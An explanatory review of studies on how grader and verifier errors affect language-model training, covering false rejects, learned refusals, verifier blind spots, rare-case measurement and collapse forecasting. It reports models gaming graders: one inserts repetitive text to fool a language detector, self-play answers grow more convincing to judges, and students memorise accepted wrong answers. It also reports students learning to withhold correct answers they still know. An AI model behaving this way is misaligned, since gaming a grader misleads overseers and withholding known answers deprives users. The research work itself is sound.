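Programs that compare an answer with an answer key often reject right answers because of their format. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 maths answers that one such checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were right. The paper counted an answer as right only if two language models accepted it, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so the share of right answers that the checker rejects may be quite different.

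In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four common checkers on correct answers that she had rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. Their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93% of the failures.

False rejects do the most harm on questions that the student seldom gets right. Training usually favours the attempts that score above the average for the question, so if every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to favour. If a student is right in 20% of attempts and makes eight, there is a 17% chance that all eight are wrong. If the checker also rejects half of the right answers, the chance that no attempt earns a reward rises to 43%. With the same checker, that chance is less than 1% on a question that the student gets right 90% of the time.

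Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, while the language models rejected every answer to only 35%. The team then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck the rejected answers. This raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one student model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a test made up of questions whose answers are hard to check. The training questions were also ones on which the checker had made mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

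#### Why the average error rate can mislead

A right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-reject rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-accept rate. The advantage of being right is therefore

1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that random errors mostly just slow learning as long as this difference is positive. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a maths test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a different model failed to learn when they reversed only 30%.

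A grader can give right answers a higher average score than wrong ones overall, but a lower one in a rare case. The heater firm's first grader rejected 2% of right answers and accepted 20% of wrong ones, so right answers earned 0.78 more on average. On dangerous faults, however, it rejected 90% of right answers. If it also accepted 20% of wrong answers there, a right answer would earn 0.1 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training would favour the wrong answer. Real graders can be this uneven. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

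In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct the training signal for how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They use an appeals step to estimate the false-reject rate during training. Their corrections improved reasoning with both artificial and real grading errors. But a correction based on overall error rates can't help with dangerous faults, where the grader ranks wrong answers above right ones.

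#### Rejections that a student can avoid

If a grader rejects right answers because of their form, the student can often learn to answer in a different form. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and made the grader reject every answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive text that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

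A student can't avoid rejection this way if the grader rejects right answers to a whole kind of question, whatever their form. Egashira and colleagues argue that training can at worst stall on such questions, because the grades provide no useful signal. The student wouldn't improve, but training wouldn't push it to give up answers it already had. Training would push it to do so if it could earn a reward by declining to answer.

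### When declining earns a reward

Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs with two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, a student trained on 750 short factual questions from one of three public collections, and the researchers tested it on about 750 others. The student made eight attempts each time it saw a question, and "I don't know" earned 0.5, halfway between the scores for a rejected and an accepted answer. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and a penalty kept the student close to its starting model.

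The main graders were five reference-free judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and each gave the probability that an answer was right. When a judge accepted every answer it rated above 50%, students hardly ever declined to answer. On questions from PopQA, one of the three collections, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after this training, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The researchers therefore raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

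Such a judge has to reject many right answers, however good it is. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a grader that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least

1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58%

of the right ones. The judge's preferences decide which ones it rejects. The strict Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it put the probability that this was right at 96%.

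Yue and Vance noticed in the training data that judges often rejected right answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. They wrote new questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones before running any model on them. Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of the former states, and Qwen did for 149. The table shows how many of these capitals the students refused to give after training on PopQA.

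| Grader | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting answers above 50% probability | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting half of all answers | 88% | 15% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of all answers | 98% | 82% |

With the strictest setting, the students still refused only 1% (Llama) and 4% (Qwen) of the present-day capitals. Strictness accounts for part of the loss of former-state capitals. The researchers also graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, until students declined as often as those trained with the strict judges. In that test, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. The rest of the loss came from which answers the judges rejected.

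#### Changing twelve verdicts

Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. It answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those. To test whether so few verdicts could cause the loss, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another judge's rejections from a fixed list. They then changed only its verdicts on the 12 right answers and trained each student twice per setting.

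| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Two versions of this grader differed on only 12 of the 750 questions. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name (0% to 13% across three runs). When the grader rejected all 12, Llama refused 90% (79% to 100% across three runs). Because the graders differed only on those 12 questions, this is strong evidence that the rejections caused the loss.

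A student's refusals also depend on which other questions the grader rejects. When graders rejected whole kinds of question but no capitals, both students learned to decline about two thirds or more of new questions, but at most 2% of questions about capitals of former states. When the researchers instead spread the rejections over arbitrary questions, Llama refused 95% of the questions about capitals of former states and 60% of those about capitals of present-day states. A student therefore learns to separate former states from present-day ones only if the grader treats them differently.

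### Why a matter of degree can become a rule

Judges rejected only some of the right answers about former states, but their students refused nearly all of them. The reward scheme suggests a reason. Suppose the grader accepts a share a of the student's answers to one kind of question, and the student can't predict which ones. If the student answers a share s of these questions and declines the rest, its average reward is

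s × a + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.5 + s × (a − 0.5)

The student earns the highest reward by answering every question of this kind if a is above one half, and by answering none if a is below one half.

The results for one judge, OLMo, come close to this. At its strictest setting, OLMo accepted 16% of Llama's right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states. Llama ended up refusing 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. It refused 62% of the questions about former-state capitals for which OLMo would have accepted its answer.

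The threshold of one half depends on how training normalizes rewards, and also on the 0.5 credit for declining. Before each update, training subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts and divides by their standard deviation. If seven attempts give the same rejected answer and one declines, the one that declines scores about 2.65. If the grader accepts the seven answers, it scores about −2.65. Any credit between 0 and 1 gives the same scores, because the division cancels its size. In such cases, whether training favors declining depends on whether the grader rejects the student's answers on more questions than it accepts them.

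Another experiment broadly supports the rule. When a grader rejected 80% of the right answers to a certain kind of question, refusals on new questions of that kind rose by 39 percentage points, compared with only 10 points when it rejected 50%.

But the rule alone doesn't explain why four rejections out of 12 were enough to make Llama refuse 85% of the capitals. The grader still accepted two thirds of the right answers, so answering should have scored better than refusing. The five former-state questions that Llama got wrong may explain part of this. The grader rejected nearly all wrong answers, so it accepted only about 8 of Llama's 17 answers about former states, or 47%. This explanation is incomplete because a student that is more confident in its right answers could learn to give those and refuse only the rest.

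The grader's general strictness also affects how often the student refuses. The OLMo judge rejected five of the 12 right answers at each of two thresholds, but Llama refused 7% of the former-state capitals with the more lenient threshold and 65% with the stricter one. A student learns nothing from a question if it gives the same answer in all eight attempts and the grader treats them alike. Llama gave many of these capitals every time, so the habit of declining probably had to spread from other questions first. A strict grader encourages declining on many of those questions, which may explain the difference.

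Yue and Vance also tried to predict the differences between judges from expected rewards alone. At the strictest setting, their predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average result for every judge. The rule can explain why partial rejection leads to near-total refusal, but not exactly how much rejection it takes.

### Withheld and forgotten answers

Yue and Vance tested whether the students had forgotten the capitals by blocking "I don't know" and similar replies while the trained students wrote their answers. Across the four judges tested at the strictest setting, Llama then gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training. Over all new questions, students of the strict Qwen judge were only 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the untrained students when neither could decline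 to answer.

Training can also destroy knowledge, as it did with the answer key for NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The key lists only a few short phrases per question, and it rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. These errors affected all kinds of question, so no single kind disappeared. Instead, Llama came to decline 70% of all new questions, and four of six Qwen runs declined all of them. When the researchers made those four models answer, they got 4% of the questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained student.

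The penalty for moving away from the starting model appears to protect knowledge. In two runs without it, Llama trained with a lenient judge and hardly ever declined to answer, but its accuracy on new questions fell from 75% before training to 39%. A developer therefore can't assume, without testing, that a model can still produce an answer it declines to give.

### Why a vote of judges keeps the loss

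Adding judges didn't help much, because they tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, again setting the thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of answers. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, depending on the student. Llama then refused to name 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused to name 85%.

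The panel was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With thresholds loose enough to accept as many wrong answers as a single judge that accepts half of all answers, it rejected only two to four of the 12. A student trained with this looser panel might have kept more of the capitals, but the researchers did not train one.

### How far the result extends

Besides questions about capitals of former states, students stopped answering many questions of the form "In what country is X?", for which judges had also rejected many right answers. Yue and Vance tested trained students on 2,569 further questions. Of the country questions that the untrained student had answered correctly and almost always in the same way, Llama refused 83% after training with strict judges, 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Qwen refused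 52%, 27% and 4%, respectively.

The evidence is less consistent with more lenient judges. When the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, there was no loss on the country questions beyond that from random rejections. Llama still refused about 40% of the questions on former-state capitals with two of the judges, though individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, it refused 3% and 7%.

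These findings are from a preprint, and both kinds of question come from the same collection. Most results are based on two to six runs. The students wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, and training changed only small adapters, so the effect may differ with full-scale training or longer answers. In three smaller students, rejections also carried over to new questions, but less strongly.

Yue and Vance also looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests by having two judges score untrained students' replies to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The judges did not reject replies in any category much more often than in the others. Since there was no blind spot for a student to learn, they did not train a student.

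### What carries over to new questions

Graders also accepted wrong answers, and students memorised many of them. In one test, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a student could recognise. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the students' wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

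The researchers compared different grading errors by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers, including those that other judges accept | 26% |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
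| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A grader's error carries over to new questions if it depends on a feature the student can recognise in the question or in its own answer, such as the question being about a former state or the answer being long. But if a grader accepted "Lyon" as the capital of one particular country, the student can only memorise that answer for that question. The same distinction applies to systematic and scattered errors in a teacher's labels.

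The speed of learning fits this explanation. Students learned wrong answers that the grader accepted mainly when they saw the same questions again, but they came to refuse whole kinds of question about as strongly after seeing 3,840 questions once as after seeing 750 questions about five times.

A grader's correct knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over either. The researchers compared two groups of students. One group was graded by the answer key, by Sonnet or by a judge that saw the correct answers, and the other was trained without outside information. The students with better-informed graders corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions. Reinforcement learning can only choose among answers the student already gives, and the student has no grader to consult on a new question.

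#### Comparison with self-play

These results seem to conflict with Zhou's study of self-play because the two studies measured different things. In Zhou's study, the judge came to accept 91% of wrong answers on new maths questions, up from 65%. That figure includes all the wrong answers the judge accepted, and other judges accepted more of them too. The 9% in the table includes only the additional acceptance by the student's own judge, which leaves out errors that convince judges in general. When Yue and Vance included those errors, 26% of the effect carried over, and the form of the answer and the kind of question explained most of the increase.

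The task probably matters as well. Zhou's model wrote a short solution with each answer, so it could learn a style of solution that judges accept and use it on any problem. A student that replies with the name of a city has much less opportunity to do this. The trivia students could also earn 0.5 by declining to answer. Zhou's training always favored an accepted answer over a rejected one, and the paper describes no reward for declining.

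Both methods penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, with penalty settings of 0.2 in the trivia study and 0.1 in Zhou's. The settings aren't directly comparable because the training methods use them differently. The penalty had a large effect in Yue and Vance's runs, where students changed 8% to 17% of their answers to new questions with it and 22% to 94% without it. One small student trained without it gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted that sentence. Neither study varied the task, the reward and the penalty separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference between their results.

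### Using the student's own vote

Instead of using a strict judge, one can keep a lenient judge and give more credit for declining to answer. Yue and Vance tried this with a credit of 0.85, after removing the division that would have cancelled it. With the Qwen judge, the Qwen student refused only 5% of the former-state capitals. But it gave 33 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 16 for a student trained with the answer key and the same credit. The difference arose because the lenient judge still rewarded many wrong answers.

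A better remedy used neither a judge nor reference answers. Before training, the researchers had the student answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

They compared this method with training on the answer key in six combinations of student and question collection. They scored each student on new questions, giving 100 points for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Students trained on their own votes scored 0.2 points lower on average than those trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. After training on PopQA, Llama refused questions about 11% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused questions about 9%.

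The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where training on Qwen's own vote scored 3.4 points below training on the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on these questions. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, that answer was right only 47% of the time, so the method rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The trained student declined only 12% of new questions and gave 28 wrong answers per 100. In two earlier runs that required 27 matching answers, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the answer key.

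Choosing how many answers must match therefore requires some held-out questions with known answers. Qwen's answers on TriviaQA were right at least half the time once 29 of them matched. Estimates of this threshold from random samples of 100 labelled questions mostly ranged from 15 to 31, so a small sample may not reveal the problem. Requiring more matches isn't a safe default either, because Llama refused 59% of the former-state capitals when all 32 answers had to agree.

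Better graders still helped where they were available. Students graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than students trained on their own votes, and those graded by a judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. Training a student on its own votes also can't correct a mistake that it makes consistently. If the heater firm's student labels a calmly worded fault "routine" in 30 of 32 attempts, the method will reward "routine" as the right answer.

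## How the losses are measured and which measurements miss them

Suppose the heater firm's model finds 90 of every 100 messages about dangerous faults, and a year later its successor finds none. These messages make up only 1% of the total, so missing them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy may even rise if the first model also raised false alarms. With false alarms on 100 of the 9,900 other messages, it labeled 9,890 out of 10,000 correctly, while a successor that labels everything "routine" gets 9,900 right.

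Even the full 0.9 points would be hard to spot on 1,000 random messages, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% can easily score between 93.6% and 96.4% by chance.

### How many rare cases a test needs

A random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten dangerous faults. If the model gets eight of them right, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from 49% to 94%. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 dangerous faults, and if the model gets 80 of them right, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. But people have to label all 10,000 messages to find those faults.

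These are Wilson intervals. For a share p of right answers among n cases, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails on small samples. For eight out of ten it gives 55% to 105%, and for ten out of ten it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 72%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well. They also recommend treating each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, so a test with thousands of questions can still have only a small sample of any one kind.

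Ten cases are enough to detect a total loss, because the confidence interval is 60% to 98% for nine out of ten and 0% to 28% for zero out of ten. Detecting a smaller loss takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the firm needs about 200 dangerous faults in each of the two tests. To find that many, it would have to label 20,000 random messages for each test, or 200,000 to detect the same fall for brown plugs.

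The cheaper solution is a *probe set*, a fixed collection of test cases that the firm gathers by type. The firm needs only 200 messages about dangerous faults, but it has to find them without the teacher's help. If the teacher picks them out of the files, it will miss the calmly worded ones, and the student will seem to do well. Accident reports and returned heaters are better sources.

Yue and Vance's hand-written questions about capitals are a probe set of this kind. Their ordinary test questions had a different weakness, because 324 of the 750 from PopQA closely resembled a training question. The researchers left out those 324 and repeated the analyses that the overlap could affect.

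The held-out verdicts used as truth also contain errors. Yue and Vance had people check 200 of them, and the people agreed with 93% of those they could decide. Agreement was 85% for answers that a trained model had refused and the researchers had counted as right, so some of the apparently lost answers were probably wrong to begin with.

A probe set can't measure what share of the model's "urgent" labels will be wrong on real messages, because the set's mix of cases is artificial. Suppose the model finds 90% of dangerous faults and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Its "urgent" labels are right 99% of the time in a probe set that is half dangerous faults, but only 48% of the time in the firm's real messages, where about 1% are dangerous faults. The firm still needs a random sample to measure this share and to test any kind of message that nobody thought to include in the probe set.

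### Finding the cause of a loss

The firm can't tell from a fall in recall whether the grader, the training method or something else caused it. Researchers have used several experimental designs to identify the cause.

Measuring how often a grader errs first requires a task with known answers that the grader can't see, such as the maths problems in Zhou's study. Applying the error rate from that task to essays or customer messages, which have no answer key, assumes that the grader errs as often on them.

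If the false-accept rate rises during training, either the grader or the answers may have changed. To find out which, Zhou froze the original judge and had it mark the student's wrong answers before and after one round of self-play. Its false-accept rate rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Because the judge was fixed and the number of wrong answers hardly changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

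Another control is a frozen student, which goes through the same rounds of testing without any training. If its error rate rises too, the questions have probably become harder. If only the trained student gets worse, training is the likely cause, though the comparison doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

Strictness alone can also cause losses, so Yue and Vance used random rejections as a comparison. In runs where students declined about equally often, those trained with judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, and those trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The students trained with judges had stopped giving most of the former-state capitals, but these totals alone would suggest that the judges did no harm beyond that of strictness alone.

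The random rejections fell on a new selection of answers each time, whereas a judge tends to reject the same answer whenever it sees it. Yue and Vance therefore also compared their copy of a judge's rejections with a fixed list of the same number of arbitrarily chosen questions. The copy affected students just as the live judge did. Compared with the arbitrary list, it made students more selective in refusing the kinds of answer that the judge would reject, by 50 percentage points for Llama and 13 for Qwen, although the Qwen result could be due to chance.

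The strongest evidence on whether grader errors cause losses comes from inserting errors by hand, as Yue and Vance did when they changed 12 verdicts and nothing else. This method can show that such errors cause a loss, but researchers have to count a real grader's errors to learn how often it makes them.

### Error rates measured through the grader

In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model, the verifier, checks each answer. The operator pays for an expensive answer only when the verifier rejects the cheap one. The operator can also train the cheap model on these replacements, in the hope that the verifier will reject fewer answers each time. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested such a loop on school maths problems, using the known answers only for measurement.

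The share of questions on which the customer receives a wrong answer is

student's error rate × false-accept rate + share with a wrong replacement

If the student is wrong on 30% of questions and the verifier accepts 45% of those wrong answers, customers receive a wrong student answer on 13.5% of questions, before counting errors in the answers that replace rejected ones. A firm without an answer key would miss this 13.5% if it used the verifier to estimate the total error rate, because the verifier has already accepted every student answer that reaches the customer. It would find errors only among the replacements.

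With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the estimated error rate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate stayed near 13% for a frozen control, so the verifier missed most errors even when the student wasn't trained, and training made the student worse.

The gap between the estimate and the truth is much larger than chance could explain with 300 test questions. The rise to 32% is less certain because it comes from a single training seed. The published intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, which can be large, as in Zhou's Gemma runs. All three researchers work at a company, AltSlate Labs, and have released their code and data.

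#### Stronger students and stronger verifiers

Rajput and colleagues then varied the size of the student without training it, keeping GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The false-accept rate rose from 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Differences among the three largest students, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error.

They attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes. But stronger students fail mainly on harder questions, which may also be harder for the verifier. Comparing the students only on questions that all of them got wrong would help separate these explanations.

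A higher false-accept rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers receive many more wrong answers. If a small student is wrong on 60% of questions and a large one on 20%, then at these false-accept rates the verifier passes wrong answers to 7% of all questions for the small student and 11% for the large one. The large student makes far fewer errors, but slightly more of them reach customers because the verifier catches a smaller share.

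On harder maths problems, where the 7-billion-parameter student was wrong 39% of the time, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers as a verifier, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the right ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier cancels the savings a cascade is meant to provide. However, even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of the answers, so most of the lost savings are due to the weak student.

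#### A loop that improves the student

The researchers wanted to study a loop that works, but training on the rejected questions harmed both students they tried, with every teacher. In the worst case, the student stopped following the required answer format and its error rate approached 100%. They therefore simulated a working loop with a simple classifier, over eight rounds of training and 20 random seeds. The simulated verifier accepts everything in a fixed blind region.

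The true error rate fell from 33% to 25%, while the rate estimated with the verifier stayed below 5%. The simulation's design largely guarantees this result, because an error that the verifier accepts never becomes a training example. The simulation is more informative about remedies. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth, and training on the errors found, lowered the final error rate only to 22%, because most checks fell outside the verifier's blind region. Using four verifiers lowered it to 14%, but their blind regions were independent, which is seldom true of real judges.

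### When the count holds but the core disappears

Counting rare cases by kind can also mislead if the kind is defined too loosely. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on pictures of clothing, 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each training set held 128 pictures, some real and the rest from the previous model. They counted any picture that a fixed classifier labelled "bag" as a bag. They also defined a core of typical bags, which the classifier scored at least as highly as the median real bag.

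In some runs, the researchers added random noise to the generated pictures before training the next model on them. With 72 real pictures in each set, more than a fifth of the final model's pictures still counted as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its value in the real data, compared with 82% without the noise.

For any region of the data, the effect of the noise is

change in share = share that enters − share that leaves

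In an average round, the noise raised the share of bags among the generated pictures from 21.8% to 24.0% but cut the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8%. There are many T-shirts, so even if the noise distorts only a small fraction of them enough to count as bags, they can outnumber the bags that no longer count as bags after distortion. Typical bags occupy a small region, and the noise moves most of them out of it and few other pictures into it.

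The heater firm could have a similar problem without any added noise. If the fault reports its model generates became vaguer each year, a classifier might still label the usual number "dangerous fault" even as details such as brown plugs and burning smells disappeared. To detect this, the firm would also need to count the reports that describe a fault in recognisable detail.

#### Forecasting six rounds from one

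Zhang and colleagues also wanted to predict how likely a mixture of real and generated data was to lose its core, without running hundreds of six-round chains for every mixture. They counted a run as a failure if the final model produced typical bags less than half as often as they occur in the real data.

The researchers first ran a few short pilot chains to collect examples of model output from different rounds. They used these examples to build training sets with a known number k of rare examples, trained one new model on each set, and recorded how much of its output was rare and how much belonged to the core.

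The next training set draws from three sources: real examples, unaltered model outputs and outputs with noise. The number of rare examples it receives is therefore the sum of three independent binomial counts, whose probabilities come from the recorded models. This gives a matrix P, whose entry P(k, j) is the chance that a set with k rare examples leads to one with j. Apart from a separate matrix for the first round, the forecast is

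risk after six rounds = μP⁶h

where μ holds the probabilities of each starting count and h(k) is the chance that a model trained on k rare examples fails. The method assumes that such a model behaves much the same in a late round as in an early one.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full chains, which makes the results more credible. They tested ten kinds of generator on two-dimensional artificial data. For nine of them, the forecast risk differed from the observed risk by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with the standard DDIM sampler, the average error was 16.4 points. Its outputs drifted further from the real data in every round, which violated the method's main assumption.

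On the clothing pictures, the forecasts for four mixtures were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points. With noise and 72 real pictures, for example, the forecast was 34.6% and the observed risk was 35.4%. A simpler method, which assumes that each model copies the shares in its training set, was off by 10.8 points. Both methods placed all four mixtures on the correct side of a 20% risk limit, so a developer who cared only about that limit would have gained nothing from the more complex method.

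Forecasts also don't hold when the process changes. Measurements made without noise predicted a risk of 8.8% in the case where 35.4% of runs failed. A test meant to identify unsuitable generators in advance was also unreliable. It classified four new generators as stable, but only two of them met all the accuracy criteria. The method has not yet been shown to work for language models, whose training sets are much larger and whose rare cases are harder to define.

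### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it requires | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on real text | Real text | General deterioration | Loss of kinds with a small share |
| Vocabulary count | Generated text | Narrower wording | Real terms giving way to irrelevant ones |
| Coverage | A list of real terms or kinds, and generated text | Kinds that the model no longer produces | Kinds that survive only in a vague or wrong form |
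| Recall by kind | Labelled real cases of each kind | Failure to recognise rare inputs | False alarms, and kinds not on the list |

Perplexity detects rapid, general failure well. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the curves from the 2024 *Nature* experiment and describes a sharp rise in perplexity within one generation, followed by a plateau. Rare cases may still be disappearing during that plateau, because perplexity is an average. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues for measures that are sensitive to the tail, because theory predicts that the tail is cut off rather than evenly thinned. It also notes that a language model's fluency and its grasp of facts can diverge.

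The firm can calculate perplexity separately for each kind of message, so that common messages can't hide a loss on dangerous faults. This may also give an earlier warning, since Xie and Hu report that performance on rare names and other uncommon cases gets worse early in the process.

Vocabulary counts need no labels, but irrelevant words can inflate them, as they did in the glaucoma notes. Coverage avoids this by counting only terms or kinds from a fixed list of real ones. But it needs a large sample, because a kind that makes up a share p of the outputs can be absent from a small one by chance. About 3/p outputs reduce that chance to 5%, so the firm would need 3,000 generated messages before the absence of brown plugs would suggest a real loss.

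Coverage measures whether rare cases appear in the messages a model writes, while recall measures how many real messages about those cases it labels correctly. A model may never mention brown plugs in the messages it writes and still correctly label a real message about one. The firm should use coverage if it trains on generated messages, recall if its model sorts real ones, and both if it does both.

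### A measurement procedure

For a firm that trains a model on another model's labels or scores, this evidence suggests the following steps.

1. Before training, list the kinds of case whose loss would do harm. Collect about 200 real examples of each without using the teacher or grader to find them, have people label them, and keep them out of training. Add a similar but common kind for comparison, as Yue and Vance did with present-day states.
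2. Run the starting model on these examples, have the grader score its right answers, and count the rejections by kind. In Yue and Vance's experiments, judges that rejected at most two of the 12 right answers about former states cost students no more than 12% of those capitals. Judges that rejected seven or more cost them between 28% and 98%.
3. Keep the grader's version and instructions fixed, keep an untrained copy of the student as a control, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
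4. After each round, report recall for each kind with a Wilson interval, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If refusals have increased, test the model again with refusals blocked to see whether it still knows the answers. For generated data, check coverage too, with both a loose and a strict definition of each kind.
5. Have people label a random sample of ordinary cases as well, including answers that the grader accepted. This measures false alarms and false accepts, and it may reveal a kind of case missing from the list.
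6. If one kind gets worse, confirm the loss on new examples, because with 50 kinds, two or three of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Then correct the grader's verdicts or the teacher's labels on that kind alone and train again. If recall recovers across several runs, those errors caused the loss.
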